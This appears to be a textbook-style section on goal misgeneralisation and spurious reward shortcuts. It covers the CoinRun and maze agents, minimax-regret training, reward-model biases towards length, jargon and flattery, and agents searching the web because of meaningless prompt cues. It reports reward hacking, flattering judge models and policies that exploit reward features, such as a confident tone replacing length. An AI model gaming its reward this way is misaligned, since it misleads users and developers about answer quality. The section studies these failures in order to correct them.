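CoinRun is a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents generalise. The character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

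The agent sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only moved right and jumped at random. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

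Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the end wall, since both fit the training levels equally well. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. In a test with 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to those estimates. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different shortcuts.

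Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. In their own version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, however, Langosco's team had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the mouse stopped using location as a cue.

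### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In CoinRun, the reward was correct because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The problem was that every training level put the coin at the end, so reaching the coin always meant reaching the end.

In reward hacking, the agent earns a high score under the reward function its designers wrote, as the program that paused Tetris did. But an agent that runs past the coin earns zero under the reward function it was trained on, so correcting that function would not help.

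An agent that simply breaks down in a new level also scores zero. To tell this apart from a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One supposes that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other that it follows a fixed set of reactions with no goal. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

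where each side is the probability of the path, averaged over the possible goals or the possible sets of reactions. In a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of coming from a goal-directed agent. A path that wandered at random after a change of starting point had a probability of about 7%. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so for CoinRun the researchers judged the goal from behaviour.

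An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal does not perfectly match the reward in training. In another game, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

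The 2% figure for CoinRun is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one. With ordinary training, that share had to be about 1% in one maze game and about 10% in two others.

Their theory explains why rare levels that separate the two goals may not be enough to correct a policy that pursues the wrong one. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the goals. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal then has an average score within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If $\alpha=0.01$, training may stop before it removes so small a loss. The theorem proves that such a policy can remain after training, but not that training will produce it.

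Group DRO dealt with small groups by minimising the loss of the worst one. The obvious equivalent here is to maximise the reward in the worst level, but this can fail when some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese in one maze, the worst reward is zero whatever the mouse learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use regret, the difference between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the policy gets:

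$$\min_\pi\ \max_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. The impossible maze has a regret of 0. A maze where the mouse could reach the cheese but runs to the corner has a regret of 1, so training concentrates on that maze. DoReMi made a similar correction for text that no model can predict well by subtracting a reference model's loss.

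A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on any mixture of the levels. In practice, an algorithm must find the high-regret levels and estimate their regret. Algorithms that did this worked when separating levels made up 1% of the levels in a game where ordinary training needed 10%. The most advanced one also edits levels to make new ones. When the researchers gave it the exact maximum reward for each level, it was robust at every positive share they tested, down to 0.001%. In the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the maximum from past attempts, because high rewards were so rare in the separating levels that it underestimated the maximum there.

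The method works without anyone naming the wrong goal in advance, but it requires a simulator that can produce levels where the intended and wrong goals call for different behavior, and a reward that is still correct in those levels.

### How a reward model learns to favour long answers

For a language model that answers open questions, no simple formula gives the right reward. Developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The usual assumption is that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ with probability

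$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward model's score. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ for the winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ of each comparison. This is the logistic loss from the earlier sections, applied to pairs.

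Only differences between the two answers matter, so any feature that is more common in winning answers can raise the score. Longer answers may win because they contain more information, and answers that agree with the user may win because people like to see their opinions confirmed. The labels do not record which property decided the choice.

The next stage trains the language model to get high scores while staying close to its original behaviour $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for this objective is proportional to

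$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. This can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. Suppose raters choose the answer with a bulleted list 65.5% of the time when only one answer has a list. A reward model that uses only this feature gives lists a bonus of $\log(0.655/0.345)=0.64$. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of writing a list then increase by a factor of $e^{6.4}$, or about 600. A model that originally used lists in half its answers would use them in 99.8%.

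A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward model's score, so the same features can become shortcuts.

### Rewritten answers reveal what raises the score

The 65.5% figure comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), in which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several popular reward models. To test the models, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority choice.

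Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and the choice was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The imbalance in the training data can be small, since raters had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none.

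A strong preference for a feature does not prove a shortcut, because people may share it. The models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and the models disagreed with people least on this feature. The reward models favoured agreement with the user no more often than people did, but three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

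Bharadwaj's team then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took a losing answer, rewrote it to add one of the features, and labelled it as the loser again. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The results differed by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
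| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. In every new pair, the answer with the feature is the rejected one, so a model can learn that the feature is always bad. BERT learned a similar new shortcut when all the added examples with passive premises had the same label.

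### Ties, and corrections that move the problem

Pairs with no winner avoid teaching the opposite preference. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add "ties", which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a spurious feature, and pick the winner at random. If $m$ is the difference in score between the two answers, the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

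This is lowest, at 0.69, when $m=0$ and the feature makes no difference. It rises to 1.13 at $m=2$. More ordinary comparisons would not have this effect, because they would contain the same correlation.

A tie has a gradient of zero if the model already scores both options equally, so Moya's team selects the ties with the largest score differences. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on two artificial tasks and tested it with the spurious correlations reversed. With 500 selected ties, it chose the better hotel 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. On a task where emojis accompanied safe answers, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers could make exact ties because they had planted the correlations themselves. To make them for natural text, someone must know the spurious feature and change it without changing the quality of the answer.

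Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized length in the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. When the model was trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A confident tone had probably become an easier way to raise the reward than a longer answer.

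Ordinary tests of reward models can fail to detect that a correction has shifted the problem, because they use a fixed collection of answers, while training moves the language model towards answers that may be rare in that collection. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on the fixed collection can distinguish such a correction from a successful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Testers can distinguish them by testing the newly trained language model's answers and tracking several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish success.

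Other results fit this warning. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tries to separate spurious from useful hidden variables before training the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score barely changes with the length of mathematical answers, but the answers came from an i.i.d. test set. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction failed on unfamiliar data. It raised one reward model's correlation with length from 0.369 to 0.441 and made no significant difference to another's.

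### Protecting groups of raters

Averaging over all comparisons can also favour the majority group of raters. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt group DRO to this problem. Each group of raters has its own comparisons, the prompt includes the group's identity, and training minimises the highest DPO loss among the groups. The algorithm adjusts the group weights much as group DRO does, and corrects for group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

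Ramesh's team tested a squared-loss version of the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The preferred answer was each country's most common one, and the rejected answer was chosen at random from the other options. Over five runs, the method achieved a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group than ordinary training did. It increased the weight of the two groups on which the model had done worst before preference training. Ramesh and colleagues note that the method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

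These groups represent people, not combinations of a label and a shortcut feature. If raters in every country favour long answers, the worst-group loss does not discourage the model from relying on length. Later work has applied the objective to other kinds of group. For example, Panaganti and colleagues grouped mathematical problems by difficulty.

### Searching the web because of a tag

An agent built on a language model may also decide when to search the web or run code. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an unnecessary search does not lower it as long as the answer is right. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent would learn to search because of a meaningless cue in the prompt.

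They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematical problems, for which a Python interpreter is useful. In each run, they added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematical problems. They then compared how often the trained model searched the web on mathematical problems with and without the cue. The mathematical training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school mathematics problems.

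| Cue | DeepMath: with / without cue | GSM8K: with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Label resembling a web index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Tag with the word "reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

Before training, the model searched on less than 0.5% of these problems even with the cue, so it had learned the shortcut from the reward. The first cue also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%. The search rate rose by only 9.5 percentage points, so extra searches can't explain the whole drop.

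With the first cue, the researchers also varied how often it appeared with factual questions.

| Share of training examples with the cue that were factual | Increase in searches on DeepMath, in points | Increase on GSM8K, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut was strong at 80% and above but largely absent at 70% and below. This threshold comes from one cue, with one run of 30 training steps at each level, so it could differ for other cues or longer training.

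Cues that suggested code, such as a Python notebook header, had little effect when they accompanied the mathematical problems. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence. Accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics hardly improved, so training had produced no successful behaviour for the cue to trigger. When they put the code cues on the factual questions instead, searches on mathematical problems rose by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning mattered too. The role of competence is less certain because the experiment compares only two tasks, which also differ in other ways.

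To remove the shortcut, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. A right answer with two needless searches then earns $1-2\times0.5=0$, the same as a wrong answer with none. Searches on mathematical problems fell to 0.3% or less with every cue, and accuracy did not fall overall. But the results with this reward cover only mathematical problems, where the agent could succeed by never searching, so they don't show whether it still searched for facts when it needed to.

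### Which classifier remedies carry over

Changing the training data to break spurious correlations also works well when models learn from reward. Moving the coin in some CoinRun levels breaks the correlation in the same way as pasting objects onto random backgrounds does for images, and including ties does so for pairs of answers. Worst-case training also works, with a correction for levels that differ in the best achievable reward.

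Methods that compare environments need some variation between them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward. But if the coin is at the end of every training level, no way of dividing the levels into environments can show that its position might change.

Using mistakes to find the rare examples, as Just Train Twice does, is also harder when a model learns from reward. A misclassified photograph comes with the right label, but an agent that runs past the coin receives only a zero, which it would also receive for falling into a hole or attempting an impossible level. High regret on a level is a better sign of a wrong goal, if someone can estimate the best achievable reward.

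The largest difference is that an agent's behavior affects which examples it learns from, while a classifier's training set stays the same. An agent that always runs right rarely turns back and finds a coin behind it, so giving more weight to its past experience may not supply the examples it lacks. Similarly, as a language model's answers change during training, the reward model's training data becomes less representative of them. Developers may therefore need new human comparisons of the language model's current answers.
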